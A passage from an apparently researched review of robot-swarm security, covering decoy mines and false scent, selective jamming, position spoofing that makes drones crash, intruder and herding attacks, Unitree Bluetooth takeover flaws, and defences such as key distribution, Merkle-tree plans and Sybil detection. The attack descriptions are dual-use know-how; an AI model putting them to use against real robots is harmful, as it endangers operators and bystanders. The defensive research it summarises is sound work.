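In Sargeant's mine-clearing simulations, the attacker needs no hostile robots. The swarm's rules come from earlier work by Kumar, Sahin and Chapman. A robot that finds a mine waits there and attracts others with scent. Once four robots have gathered, the mine counts as disarmed and they move on. Even without an attacker, thirty robots might spread out over ten mines, three at each, and wait forever for a fourth.

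Sargeant first placed four or nine false mines among the real ones. Robots that found a false mine released scent that drew in others, so here the honest robots did spread the deception, and the attacker had to provide only the decoys. No number of robots could disarm a false mine, and eventually nearly the whole swarm was stuck waiting.

The second attack used devices that released false scent. The scent from four devices covered 3.24% of the area, and the scent from nine covered 7.29%. A robot that entered one of these patches followed the scent to its strongest point and found no mine there. It moved past that point, sensed the scent weakening, turned back, and repeated this indefinitely. Sargeant assumed that the attacker never ran out of scent.

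The countermeasures let robots abandon a suspicious place. For false mines, each robot counted the robots around it. If enough had gathered to disarm a mine and the mine was still there, they treated it as false and moved away until they no longer sensed any scent. For false scent, a robot moved away if it reached a peak and found no mine. This rule also freed robots from false peaks that form without an attacker, where the scents of two real mines overlap.

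Both rules let the swarm finish clearing the mines. With four false mines, it took about as long as it did without an attack, and with nine it tended to take longer. Under the false scent attack, however, it took so long that Sargeant considered the defence impractical. A robot that escaped one patch of scent often ran into another, and it ignored real mines while moving away. False scent covers a wide area from the start, whereas a false mine has no effect until a robot finds it.

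Sargeant also added a timeout, mainly for robots stuck waiting at real mines. A waiting robot leaves after a set time. The timeout also frees robots waiting at false mines, but it sometimes makes robots leave a real mine before enough others have arrived. It doesn't directly help robots circling in false scent, because they never enter the waiting state.

### Blocking digital trails

An attacker can also mislead a swarm by removing traces. Kelly, Richter and Guirguis, in *Stealthy Attacks on Pheromone Swarming*, studied robots that store trails as numbers on a digital map and share them by radio. Each robot puts a repellent mark on the square it has just left, which encourages the others to spread out. A robot that does not receive the mark treats the square as free, so the missing message itself misleads it. In Sargeant's search, by contrast, directions lost to scattered jamming could arrive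 by another route.

The attacker in this study knows the position and map of every robot and blocks only the most useful signals. In simulations with three robots, one version of the attack blocked a robot's messages only when another robot was nearby. Depending on the distance that counted as nearby, it blocked about 10% to 50% as many signals as an attack that jammed everything, but caused 45% to 99% as many collisions. A weaker version, which blocked messages only to nearby robots, did little harm because more distant robots passed the marks on.

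Kelly and colleagues also tried the attacks on small wheeled robots on a grid of 24 squares, with eight runs of each kind. Without an attack, the robots completed 100 steps with no collisions. Blocking all messages caused the first collision after 23 steps on average, with 46 signals blocked by then. The selective attack caused a collision after 14 steps by blocking only three signals. Adding a target that attracted the robots made the selective attack much less efficient, though still more efficient than blocking everything.

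In these experiments, a server relayed the robots' maps, and the researchers interrupted the messages there rather than jamming radio signals. A real attacker would also struggle to learn the positions and maps of all the robots.

### Could an attacker abuse the warnings?

Aswale and colleagues recognised that their defence had to be hard to exploit, but the malicious ants in their simulations never lay the warning scent, so the defence remains untested against an attacker who does. Such an attacker could probably cancel a true trail by covering it with warnings, because ants ignore food scent wherever the warning is stronger, regardless of who laid the warning.

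Aswale and colleagues describe a similar attack in nature, in which ants raid other colonies using a "propaganda" scent that the victims mistake for their own alarm signal. They panic and scatter, and the raiders carry off the victims' young.

False warnings may even be harder to correct than false traces that attract robots. Robots that follow a false food trail can detect that there is no food when they arrive, whereas robots that obey a false warning stay away from the evidence that would disprove it.

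This matters for recent designs that use repellent marks simply to save time. Pena-Caballero, Tarawneh and Lu (2026), in *Adaptive Repulsive Pheromone Clustering for Foraging Robot Swarms*, simulated 16 robots that report where they have searched. The nest combines these reports into a map and sends robots outside the searched areas. The method often sped up collection, but the experiments included no attackers. A malicious robot could presumably hide a rich area by reporting it as searched. Robots in this design also search at random and return to places where they found something before, but this would give only partial protection.

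Sargeant's rule for false mines has a similar weakness in principle. If hostile robots gathered at a real mine without helping to disarm it, the honest robots there could classify it as false and leave.

One possible safeguard is to have a few robots ignore traces altogether. In *From Pheromones to Policies*, having as few as 1% of individuals do this could help a swarm leave an outdated location, but no attacker was there to keep renewing the trail.

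### Trails on physical robots

All the attacks on robot or ant trails described here were simulated, except for the small trials by Kelly and colleagues. Trails are hard to reproduce even in a laboratory. *GenGrid* (2025) notes that designers can't control how a chemical trail spreads and evaporates, and that electronic tags in the floor give only a coarse trail. Many researchers therefore use light. *Testing the limits of pheromone stigmergy in high-density robot swarms* lists earlier experiments with projected light, television screens and glowing paint, none of which used more than ten robots.

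In *Phormica* (Salman, Garzón Ramos and colleagues, 2020), small robots left trails by shining ultraviolet light on a floor that changes colour in response, and the trails were used in three group tasks. Robots in *ColCOSΦ* (2019) reliably told several kinds of artificial scent apart, which a separate warning trail would require. In *Artificial pheromone for path selection by a foraging swarm of robots* (Campo, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2010), 20 real robots stored the trail values themselves instead of marking the ground, and the swarm could choose a new path when a resource became unavailable.

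The technology used for the trails affects what an attacker can do. Trail values stored on robots could carry an identity, but a captured robot could falsify them. If a computer projects the trails, it could record which robot laid each mark, but an attacker who took over the computer could redraw every trail at once. Marks on a light-sensitive floor, like scent, don't show which robot left them, and anyone with a suitable lamp might be able to add more.

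Robots can also misread genuine marks. *Bio-Inspired Swarm Navigation on Resource-Constrained Robots for GPS-Denied Environments* (Sheikder, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured accuracy of 88.7% in detecting light-based trails. With errors this common, finding nothing at the end of a trail is weak evidence of an attack.

Real ants offer some evidence that false scent works outside simulation. Pest-control researchers have tried to disrupt the foraging of invasive Argentine ants with a synthetic attractant. *Alternative Methods of Ant (Hymenoptera: Formicidae) Control* reports that other ant species competed better for food when the chemical saturated the surroundings. Researchers later could not detect the chemical in the Argentine ants' own trails, although it attracted them strongly at unnaturally high concentrations. An attacker may therefore not need to copy a swarm's signal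 exactly, as long as the robots respond to the substitute in the same way.

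## How can an attacker steer or break up a moving swarm?

Robots that travel in formation keep adjusting their course in response to their neighbours, so an attacker who changes where one robot is, or where it appears to be, can move the others too. Depending on the robots' steering rules, the group may crash, open a gap, split up or turn around.

### Three pulls on every drone

In drone swarms like those that Yao and colleagues study, each aim of the steering rule produces a velocity, and the drone flies along their weighted sum:

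**v** = *w*₁**d** + *w*₂**c** + *w*₃**f**

The vector **d** points towards the destination, **c** points away from obstacles and from neighbours that are too close, and **f** points towards neighbours that are too far away, which holds the formation together. The weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ set how much each aim counts. No term in the sum has absolute priority, so the others can cancel the push away from an obstacle.

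Suppose a drone is flying north at 4 metres per second, and the centre of a round obstacle with a radius of 3 metres lies 20 metres straight ahead. To avoid it, the rule pushes the drone east at 1 metre per second. A neighbour to the west is at the right distance, so it exerts no pull. Writing each velocity as (east, north), with the weights already included, the sum is

(0, 4) + (1, 0) + (0, 0) = (1, 4)

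Five seconds later the drone is 5 metres east of the obstacle's centre, so it passes safely. Now suppose that the neighbour appears to be 5 metres further west, and that every extra metre adds a pull of 0.3 metres per second:

(0, 4) + (1, 0) + (−1.5, 0) = (−0.5, 4)

This course would take the drone within 2.5 metres of the centre, so it would hit the obstacle. If the neighbour appeared to be 10 metres further west, the sum would be (−2, 4), and the drone would pass safely on the other side. A bigger disturbance is therefore not always more dangerous.

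Real drones recalculate the sum repeatedly, and the push from an obstacle usually grows as they approach it. They crash if that push grows too slowly to overcome the neighbour's pull.

### A false position for one drone, a crash for another

The false satellite positions described earlier exploit this weighted sum. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2023) introduced the attack, and Yao and colleagues extended the work in 2026. Their attacker can falsify only one drone's position and cannot add drones of its own, but it knows the swarm's control algorithm and route, and the location of an obstacle along the way. An attacker without this advance knowledge would have a much harder task.

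In the main example, five simulated drones are making a delivery, and drone 5 steers around an obstacle in its path when there is no interference. The attacker then shifts the position that drone 4 perceives and reports. The distance between drones 4 and 5 grows, so the formation term pulls drone 5 towards drone 4 and into the obstacle. The attack worked with offsets of both 5 and 10 metres.

Most defences for single drones ignore errors of up to 10 metres, because ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by that much. A lone drone can often tolerate such an error, but in a swarm the neighbours also steer by the false position. Yao and colleagues argue that defences based on consensus don't help either. Those defences look for a robot that behaves inconsistently, such as one that reports different positions to different neighbours, but in this attack every drone receives the same false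 position. The cause is also harder to find because the drone that crashes is not the one with the false position.

### Looking for these crashes before a mission

Yao and colleagues built two tools that search for such crashes in simulation. Both use fuzzing, which tests software by running it with many different inputs and watching for failures.

The first tool, SwarmFuzzGraph, runs a mission without an attack and maps how strongly each drone influences the others. It then focuses on influential drones and on potential victims that pass close to the obstacle, and adjusts the simulated attack step by step to bring the victim closer to the obstacle. The second tool, SwarmFuzzBinary, relies on the effect in the vector example. If a drone passes an obstacle on one side without interference and on the other side under the strongest interference, some level in between should make it crash. The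 tool searches for that level by repeatedly halving the range.

The researchers tried both tools on two published control algorithms. The Vicsek algorithm, which other researchers had flown on 30 real drones, guides a group to a destination and gives more weight to formation than to avoiding collisions. The Olfati-Saber algorithm is for exploring areas with many obstacles and gives more weight to avoiding collisions. Each tool searched 100 missions for every combination of swarm size (5, 10 or 15 drones) and offset (5 or 10 metres). Without an attack, none of the missions had a collision. The table shows the average share of missions in which each tool found a way to cause a collision or stop a drone from making progress.

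| Testing tool | Vicsek algorithm | Olfati-Saber algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| SwarmFuzzGraph | 48.8% | None found |
| SwarmFuzzBinary | 60.2% | 86.5% |

The tools could rerun a mission until something went wrong, so these figures are not the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The results also depended heavily on the search strategy. With five drones and an offset of 10 metres, SwarmFuzzGraph found a weakness in 49% of Vicsek missions, while a version that chose everything at random found one in 8%.

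The figures also do not show that the Vicsek algorithm is safer, since its missions had one obstacle and the Olfati-Saber missions had 14. They do show that giving priority to avoiding collisions is not enough to prevent them. In one Olfati-Saber case, the false position drew a drone towards an obstacle, where it stopped to avoid a crash. Other drones hemmed it in, and one of them flew into it. In another case, two drones collided because their paths crossed while one was steering around an obstacle.

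Larger swarms were more vulnerable. With an offset of 5 metres, SwarmFuzzBinary's success rate rose from 28% with five drones to 83% with 15 on the Vicsek algorithm, and from 61% to 97% on the Olfati-Saber algorithm. Yao and colleagues attribute this to crowding. All the swarms started within the same area, so the larger ones were also denser. A large swarm with wide spacing might be less vulnerable, but the experiments did not separate the effect of size from that of density.

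Designers can use such tools to find fragile missions before any drone takes off. They can then change the formation where drones pass close to obstacles, choose weights that allow for errors in position, or have each drone check its satellite position against readings from its other sensors. But a test that finds no weaknesses does not prove that a swarm is safe. SwarmFuzzGraph found none in the Olfati-Saber algorithm, but SwarmFuzzBinary then found weaknesses in most of the algorithm's missions. SwarmFuzzBinary checks every pair of drones, so it is slower, taking about four times as long on the Vicsek algorithm.

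All these results come from a simulator without wind or other environmental noise. The Raven tool's developers also tested false data on small drones, which provides some evidence from real hardware. Their paper, *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems*, reports five design flaws in two collision-avoidance algorithms and proposes countermeasures.

### Intruders that open a gap

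An intruder that moves among the robots can disturb their spacing without falsifying any data. In *Adversarial Impacts on Autonomous Decentralized Lightweight Swarms*, Wolf, Cooley and Borowczak (2020) simulated this attack on a swarm that surrounds a target to guard or inspect it. Each robot keeps a set distance from the target and moves away from its nearest neighbour at a slight angle, which makes the ring rotate. The robots don't communicate, so they cannot check whether a neighbour belongs to the swarm.

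The intruders follow almost the same rules, but they keep their distance only from each other and spread out at a fifth of the normal pace. They enter the ring together and slowly move apart, driving the honest robots ahead of them. The honest robots bunch up on one side and leave a gap on the other.

Wolf and colleagues ran 9,072 simulations and measured the largest gap as a share of the ring's circumference. Gaps exist without an attack too, and the last column below shows how large they would be if the honest robots were evenly spaced.

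| Honest robots | Intruders | Average largest gap under attack | Gap with even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 23.5% | 12.5% |
| 64 | 2 | 6.5% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 8 | 7.8% | 1.6% |

Wolf and colleagues conclude that the attack works better against small swarms. It did open larger gaps in them in absolute terms, but the larger swarm was disrupted more relative to its normal spacing. Its largest gap was four to five times the normal one, compared with about twice for the swarm of eight. Adding intruders hardly helped against the large swarm and made the attack less effective against small ones, because a few intruders could move further apart than many.

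The size of the gap depended strongly on the balance between the two rules. When robots moved twice as far to avoid a neighbour as to correct their distance from the target, the intruders never opened a gap. With the other three settings, the average gap was between 16% and 19%. The first setting may not be a reliable defence, because the intruders always used the same setting as the swarm. An attacker could choose a different one, which Wolf and colleagues did not test.

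Packing the robots more tightly also made the attack less effective, but the simulations did not record collisions, which Wolf and colleagues expect to become more common in a denser ring. Yao and colleagues' results suggest this is a serious drawback, since crowded swarms were the easiest to make crash.

### What close flying reveals about a swarm's rules

In tests by Jung and colleagues, a single hostile drone could bring down a group without touching it. In one mission, four drones carried an object on strings while an obstacle moved nearby. When the hostile drone flew between the leader and a follower, the leader moved away from it. This movement, combined with the other pulls on the leader, sent the leader into the obstacle, which it could avoid when the hostile drone was absent. The researchers reproduced the crash with real drones in a laboratory, and the whole group fell to the ground.

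The researchers also repaired the flaws they found, and the algorithms' developers confirmed 34 of the 42 fixes. Some repairs caused new problems. To stop drones from flying into walls while rejoining their group, the researchers capped the strength of every pull and made the push from obstacles much stronger than the cap. This stopped the crashes, but the swarm often got stuck. Another repair made the leader wait for slow drones, and a third made drones react more strongly to obstacles. Together, these could stall the swarm, because some drones kept dodging while the others kept waiting for them. After the researchers retuned the combined repairs, 24 hours of further testing found no flaws in that algorithm.

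In three of the four algorithms, drones reacted too weakly to nearby objects, and one hostile drone could slow down the entire swarm. In the fourth, drones reacted so strongly to outside objects that they crashed into each other. Designers therefore can't make a swarm safe simply by making drones react more strongly.

A later tool, *RSFuzz* (2024), also sends drones to interfere with a mission without making contact. It guides its search for weaknesses by measuring how well the swarm keeps to its expected behaviour. Designers can use RSFuzz, SwarmFuzzGraph and SwarmFuzzBinary to find weaknesses in simulation, but an attacker with the same software might find them too.

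### Herding one swarm with another

A whole group of intruders can change a swarm's direction of travel. Hindes, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Redirecting counter-moving swarms through collision*, modelled two groups, red and blue, that meet while heading in different directions. Each robot has a preferred velocity, moves towards robots that are further away and avoids those that are very close. In the simplest version, robots respond to both groups in the same way. After meeting, the groups either separate again or merge into one flock. If they merge, the flock travels at the average of all the preferred velocities:

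*U* = (*N*ᵣ*u*ᵣ + *N*ᵦ*u*ᵦ) / (*N*ᵣ + *N*ᵦ)

Here *N*ᵣ and *N*ᵦ are the numbers of red and blue robots, and *u*ᵣ and *u*ᵦ are their preferred velocities. In one simulation, 20 blue robots preferred to move right at 0.05 metres per second, and ten red robots preferred to move left at 0.16. The average is (−1.6 + 1)/30 = −0.02, so the smaller red group turned the larger blue group around, and the merged flock moved slowly to the left.

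Hindes and colleagues also found that, for large groups, the minimum number of red robots needed to reverse the blue ones does not depend on the number of blue robots. To hold a blue robot back, the red robots' combined pull on it must match its forward drive. That pull depends on the number of red robots, and adding blue robots does not weaken it. If the blue robots' preferred speed doubles, the attacker needs twice as many red ones.

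The red robots must also be fast enough to shift the average, which makes large swarms harder to reverse. In a series of simulations with 20 blue robots, it took at least seven red ones, with a preferred speed about 2.9 times that of the blue robots. By the same formula, seven red robots would need to be nearly 29 times as fast to reverse 200 blue ones. In practice, the red robots' top speed would limit the attacker, who would then need more of them.

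The outcome is different if the blue robots recognise the red ones and move away while the red ones chase them. Steering then works only if the attraction felt by a typical red robot is stronger than the repulsion felt by a typical blue one, after allowing for how strongly each robot holds to its preferred velocity. Each additional red robot increases the repulsion, so a small group of pursuers works better than a large one, and too many drive the blue swarm away instead of steering it.

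Hindes and colleagues tested their theory in simulations of particles and wheeled robots. The robots shared information about their state across the whole group, and the model did not include communication delays, so the exact thresholds may not apply to real swarms.

Defenders can also use herding, as Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) did in *Task-Oriented Formation Decision via Reinforcement Learning* to keep an attacking swarm away from a protected area. Their attackers steer by a sum of three terms, much like the flocking rule: towards the protected area, away from the defenders and away from each other. The defenders exploit the attackers' tendency to move away from them. They form an open arc between the attackers and the area, close it into a ring around the attackers, and then move the ring to a safe place with the attackers still inside.

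Earlier herding methods mostly needed defenders that were more agile than the attackers. In these simulations the attackers' top speed was 25% higher than the defenders', so the defenders had to compensate by adjusting their formation. Software trained in simulation controlled the formation's position in two directions, its orientation, the spacing between robots and the size of the opening. The software was not given the weights of the attackers' three aims, but it could observe their movements. Wang and colleagues also tried the method on physical robots, with seven defenders and three attackers.

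The method depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that a central navigation system detects all the attackers and tells the defenders where they are, so the defence is not fully decentralised. The second is that attackers cannot pass between two defenders that are close enough together, but an attacker willing to risk a collision might break through. Herding works best against robots that put their own safety first, which is what designers normally want robots to do.

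### Ten drones and an intruder outdoors

Outdoor flights are a valuable check on simulations, because simulated robots don't have to cope with gusts of wind or delayed messages. In *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025), Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues flew ten drones near Bordeaux in winds of 18 to 22 kilometres per hour and sent another drone towards the centre of the group.

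Each drone responded to the two neighbours with the most influence on it. In these flights, the researchers fixed how strongly each drone turned towards those neighbours and varied how strongly it matched their headings. With weak alignment, the drones stayed together in a loose cluster but flew in different directions. With strong alignment, they all flew in the same direction. The researchers measured this with polarisation, which is 1 when all headings agree and close to 0 when they cancel out.

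Polarisation fluctuates most in a narrow transition between the two states, even without an intruder. In many physical systems, the response to a small disturbance is proportional to the size of the spontaneous fluctuations, so a swarm near the transition should also be the most sensitive to an intruder.

The flights gave broadly similar results. Verdoucq and colleagues report that the intruder disturbed the swarm most near the transition. In one run, the swarm turned sharply together when the intruder came from the front, and its polarisation briefly dropped. When the intruder came from the side, polarisation fell until the intruder had passed through the centre of the group. In both cases the drones regained strong alignment within five to six seconds. When alignment was very strong, the drones kept flying the same way even while avoiding the intruder.

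In another run, the intruder split the swarm vertically into two groups, which rejoined about five seconds after it left. Near the transition, polarisation rose during this encounter instead of falling. The swarm was therefore sensitive in both runs, but an attacker could not count on disordering it.

The researchers simulated each condition 200 times to examine the response more closely. Loosely aligned swarms mainly spread out, by about twice as much as strongly aligned ones. Strongly aligned swarms stayed compact and changed their speed and direction instead. Swarms near the transition spread out considerably and also changed their speed and direction, but they recovered faster than strongly aligned ones.

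The quick recovery is encouraging, but the test was mild. The drones had a separate rule for avoiding the intruder, so they never mistook it for a member, unlike the robots in Wolf and colleagues' simulated ring. The intruder flew straight at the group and did not adapt to its response. It also waited outside the arena after each pass to let the swarm settle, so the flights don't show how the swarm would cope with an intruder that stayed or came straight back.

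The evidence has other limits. The researchers repeated each scenario at least twice, and one measurement near the transition did not fit the trend, which they attribute partly to the small amount of data. The transition occurred at stronger alignment in flight than in the simulations, so a designer who relied on simulation alone would have misjudged where the swarm was most sensitive. Each drone had its own control program, but the commands passed through a ground station, so the system still physically depended on a central computer.

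### The price of a quick response

A swarm near the transition can respond quickly to a real threat because a change in one drone's heading spreads easily through the group. Verdoucq and colleagues acknowledge that the same sensitivity makes it more vulnerable to measurement errors and changes in the environment. A deliberately false position or heading would affect the swarm in the same way as a measurement error, although the researchers did not test this.

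Strong alignment steadied the swarm against an outsider, but it also makes drones follow their neighbours' headings more closely, including false headings reported by a hostile neighbour. In flocking simulations by Saulnier and colleagues, a team that simply averaged its members' headings ended up following the member that reported false ones. The right alignment strength therefore depends partly on whether the designer is more worried about intruders or hostile members.

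Verdoucq and colleagues suggest adjusting alignment during a mission, with strong alignment for travelling and weaker alignment for exploring or reacting to threats. In their flights, drones took about five seconds to go from loose to aligned motion, but about 15 seconds to loosen again. If a swarm tightened its formation whenever an intruder approached, an attacker might be able to interrupt a search by returning every few seconds, before the drones could spread out.

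## What does an attacker gain by capturing or taking over a robot?

An attacker who captures a robot can study its rules, copy its keys, give it a new goal and return it to a swarm that still accepts it as a member. The attacker then has both a hostile insider and the knowledge needed for subtler attacks.

### A loss that nobody investigates

The redundancy that helps a swarm survive losses also makes a capture easy to overlook. Sargeant points out that since the swarm keeps operating as normal, the attacker can take as long as necessary to examine the robot. The attacker may not need to catch a working robot, because broken ones that the swarm has left behind may contain the same information and be easier or safer to collect.

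A swarm could treat a long absence as a warning. Chen and Ng propose that whenever two robots meet, they exchange signed records of which robots they have met before. A robot that is missing from everyone's recent records comes under suspicion. Suppose that there are *N* robots, and that any two of them meet in a given period with probability *p*. The probability that a robot hears nothing about a particular honest member for three periods is then about

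(1 − *p*)^(3 + 3*Np*)

With 25 robots and a 33% chance of meeting, this is less than 0.002%. With 48 robots and a 17% chance, it is about 0.6%. Each robot then keeps track of 47 others, so on average about 0.3 honest robots would look missing to it. The formula also assumes that robots meet at random, but a robot exploring a distant area could look suspicious for longer. An attacker who works quickly could also return a captured robot before the other robots count it as missing.

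### From captured robot to hostile member

A captured robot's software contains the rules the attacker needs to know, such as how far apart robots stay and what makes them change tasks. Designers can make this information harder to extract, but Sargeant doubts that any device can withstand an attacker with enough time, equipment and expertise. Swarm robots may have to work in places the attacker controls, whereas an ordinary computer can be locked in a building.

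Once attackers understand the rules, they can build matching robots, so the number of hostile robots no longer depends on how many they capture. They can also return the captured robot with a different goal. Sargeant describes robots that behave normally until a command, a location or the passing of time triggers the attack. Someone with access to the factory or supply chain could plant such robots before the swarm is deployed.

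Reprogramming one robot directly changes only that robot's goal. To change the others' goals, the attacker can spread false messages through the swarm or try to reach all the robots at once. Some swarms have a one-way channel that lets the owner load the same program onto every robot. An attacker who could forge updates on this channel would not need to exploit the robots' interactions.

Forged updates are a realistic concern. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a flaw in robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. Attackers can obtain the key material that protects the robots' update files, so they can alter a file that the robot will still accept as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect all of Unitree's models as of February 2026.

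### One flaw in every robot

Robots in a swarm usually run the same software. Sargeant cites a warning that in sensor networks whose nodes share software, one suitable bug could let an attacker control the whole network. Attackers can look for such bugs in a robot they have captured or, if the model is on sale, bought.

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw of this kind in two four-legged and two humanoid Unitree models. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), the robots used Bluetooth to help owners set up Wi-Fi, and protected this feature with encryption keys built into their software. Makris had published the keys in July, and anyone who had them could take complete control of a robot within Bluetooth range.

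The researchers warned that a hijacked robot could then find and take over others nearby without human help. If every hijacked robot took over one more each minute, one could become more than a thousand in ten minutes, provided enough robots were within range. However, their published demonstration only showed how to restart a robot. Unitree said on 29 September 2025 that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

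*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the researcher Olivier Laflamme found another way to take over Unitree's G1 humanoid through Bluetooth. Laflamme also tested how an infection spreads from robot to robot, but with only two robots in the same room. This work makes the danger more concrete but does not show how far an infection would spread through a large group.

Part of this attack relied on Unitree's cloud service, which gave out a robot's key without checking that the requester owned it. Unitree added this check by early August 2026, which closed the gap for all robots at once. The remaining flaws are in the software on each robot and are harder to fix. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, lists versions up to 1.5.2 as affected. On 28 August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable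 Root RCE* (2026) reported that no accessible guidance from Unitree confirmed which version would fix these flaws.

The Unitree robots are not a swarm in the sense used here, but swarm robots are also often identical, and they have to stay in contact with their neighbours to work. One expert advised Unitree owners to switch off Bluetooth, but a swarm that depends on the vulnerable channel cannot switch it off and keep working.

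### What encryption and signatures can protect

Encryption hides a message from anyone without the right key. A digital signature lets the receiver check which key signed a message and whether anybody has altered it since. Adding a timestamp or a single-use number to each message prevents replay attacks. These methods don't protect against jamming, which stops messages from arriving.

Chen and Ng compare what conventional methods can do across different kinds of swarm and attacker. The table summarises their comparison for robots that send each other direct messages.

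| Attacker | Conventional protection |
|---|---|
| Outsider who only listens | One encryption key shared by all robots |
| Outsider who alters or forges messages | A certified signing key for each robot, or a set of preinstalled keys |
| Insider already known to be hostile | New keys for the other robots, if the owner can still broadcast to the swarm |
| Insider not yet identified | None of these methods is enough |

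These methods do not directly protect swarms that rely on observation or scent. But according to *Security in Swarm Robotics*, electronic markers used in place of scent could hold encrypted messages with an expiry time.

How much an attacker can read after capturing one robot depends on how the owner distributed the encryption keys. If all robots share one key, capturing any of them lets the attacker read every message. Alternatively, the owner can give each robot a random selection of keys from a large pool. Two robots can then communicate directly if they have a key in common, and otherwise have to relay messages through other robots. Giving each robot more keys lets more pairs communicate directly, but each capture then reveals more keys.

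The table shows this trade-off for an illustrative pool of 1,000 keys. The last two columns show the share of links between uncaptured robots that the attacker could read, assuming each link uses one key.

| Keys in each robot | Pairs that can communicate directly | Links exposed by one capture | Links exposed by ten captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key shared by all | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 from the pool | 33% | 2% | 18% |
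| 50 from the pool | 93% | 5% | 40% |
| An individual private key | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Individual private keys look best here, but they require public-key cryptography, which uses more energy and computing power. *Security in Swarm Robotics* describes it as too demanding for some robots. Chen and Ng are more optimistic because even small, cheap computers can now run it.

If each robot has its own key, capturing one robot does not expose the links between the others, but the attacker can still use the captured robot to send false reports. A signature proves which key signed a report, but not who now controls that key or whether the report is true.

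A swarm could respond by acting on a report only when several robots have confirmed it, as in some proposals for networks of road vehicles. This requires robots to have individual identities. Otherwise, a single robot could send the same report repeatedly until it appeared to have enough support.

### A mission that robots can check but not read

Designers can also limit the information each robot carries. In many earlier swarms, every robot carried the full set of rules for moving from one step of the mission to the next, so capturing one could reveal the whole plan. In *Secure and secret cooperation in robot swarms*, Castelló Ferrer, Hardjono and colleagues (2019) instead store the plan as a Merkle tree, or hash tree.

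A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code. The same data always produce the same code, but there is no practical way to calculate the data from the code. Each step of the mission combines something a robot senses, such as a red object, with an action, such as carrying it to a target. If *h*ₛ is the hash of what the robot senses and *h*ₐ the hash of the action, the code for step *i* is

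*H*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ₛ, *h*ₐ)

The operator then combines these codes in pairs until a single code, the root, represents the entire mission. For four steps,

root = *H*( *H*(*H*₁, *H*₂), *H*(*H*₃, *H*₄) )

Every robot receives the tree before the mission starts. The robot wanders around, hashes what it senses together with each action it can perform, and compares each result with the code for the current step. If one matches, the robot performs that action.

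The robot can then prove to others that it knows what the step was. For step 2, it sends *h*ₛ, *h*ₐ, *H*₁ and *H*(*H*₃, *H*₄). The receiver uses the first two codes to calculate *H*₂, combines this with *H*₁, and combines the result with *H*(*H*₃, *H*₄). If the final code matches the root, the receiver marks step 2 as complete and moves on to step 3.

This protects honest robots against one kind of goal manipulation. Adding a step or changing an instruction changes the root, so a false instruction fails the check even if it comes from a trusted member.

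Castelló Ferrer and colleagues tested the method on two missions, in simulation and with real robots. In one, up to 16 robots delivered two to eight coloured items in a set order. In the other, 16 to 28 robots formed a maze by stopping on 16 particular squares. The robots completed both missions without a readable copy of the plan, and the largest group exchanged only about 70 kilobytes of proofs in total. The method would also suit much longer missions. For a plan with 7,541 steps, based on the number of pieces in a LEGO model, each robot would need 235 kilobytes of memory and could check a proof in about two milliseconds.

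The operator has to fix the order of the steps in advance, and changing it later requires a new root from a source the robots trust. *Secure Encoded Instruction Graphs for End-to-End Data Validation in Autonomous Robots* (2020) relaxes the fixed-order requirement by encoding all the ways robots can complete a mission, and demonstrates the idea on a navigation task.

A more serious weakness, which Castelló Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge, is that a valid proof does not show that the robot performed the action. They suggest including the location in each step or having other robots verify the work.

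The secrecy is also weaker than it seems when there are few possible steps. Honest robots find each step by trying combinations, and an attacker with a captured robot can do the same without carrying out the mission. Identifying a step would take at most eight guesses in the delivery mission, which had eight colours and one action, and at most 25 in the maze, which had 25 squares and one action. An attacker could recover either plan almost instantly, then send valid proofs for steps that nobody had carried out, causing honest robots to skip those steps. A random code attached to each object could prevent this, because robots would have to find the object to learn its code. The experiments showed that the method is practical, but they included no attackers and so did not test how well it resists capture.

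### One robot posing as many

Requiring several robots to confirm a report doesn't help if one robot can pose as several, which is called a Sybil attack. If the swarm shares a single key, an attacker who has captured one robot can invent any number of members. If each robot has its own certified key, the attacker can use only the identities whose keys they hold, but a trusted authority must issue the certificates. This is awkward in an open swarm, where deciding which robots to admit is already a problem. Computer scientist John Douceur showed in 2002 that any practical distributed network without a central authority is vulnerable to Sybil attacks.

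Gil, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Guaranteeing spoof-resilient multi-robot networks*, describe drones that serve robots on the ground, which broadcast their positions. An attacker invents a cluster of robots to draw the drones away from the real ones. The invented robots have no radios of their own, so all their signals come from the attacker's transmitter. The researchers therefore look for evidence of the deception in the radio signals rather than in the content of the messages.

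A drone can expose fake identities by spinning on the spot while it receives Wi-Fi signals. Its software combines measurements from different points in the turn to work out how much of each signal arrives from each direction, which would normally require a bulky array of antennas. Because walls and objects reflect the signal, each transmitter produces a pattern that depends on its position and is very hard to fake. Two identities with the same pattern probably share a transmitter. The direction of a signal can also be inconsistent with the position a robot reports.

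From these comparisons, the drone gives each robot a confidence score *α* between 0 and 1. It can then ignore robots that score below 0.5, or give every robot a weight equal to its score. If *ρ*ᵢ(*q*) is how much robot *i*'s request adds to the importance of place *q*, the drones position themselves according to

*ρ*(*q*) = *α*₁*ρ*₁(*q*) + *α*₂*ρ*₂(*q*) + …

An invented robot with a score near zero therefore has almost no influence. Gil and colleagues tested the method indoors with real drones and up to ten ground robots, and compared it with a simpler method based only on signal strength.

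| Attacker | Fakes detected | Honest robots wrongly flagged | Fakes detected by signal strength | Honest robots wrongly flagged by signal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 96.3% | 3.0% | 81.5% | 9.1% |
| Moving | 96.3% | 6.1% | 85.2% | 6.1% |
| Varying its transmission power | 100% | 3.0% | 74.1% | 27.3% |

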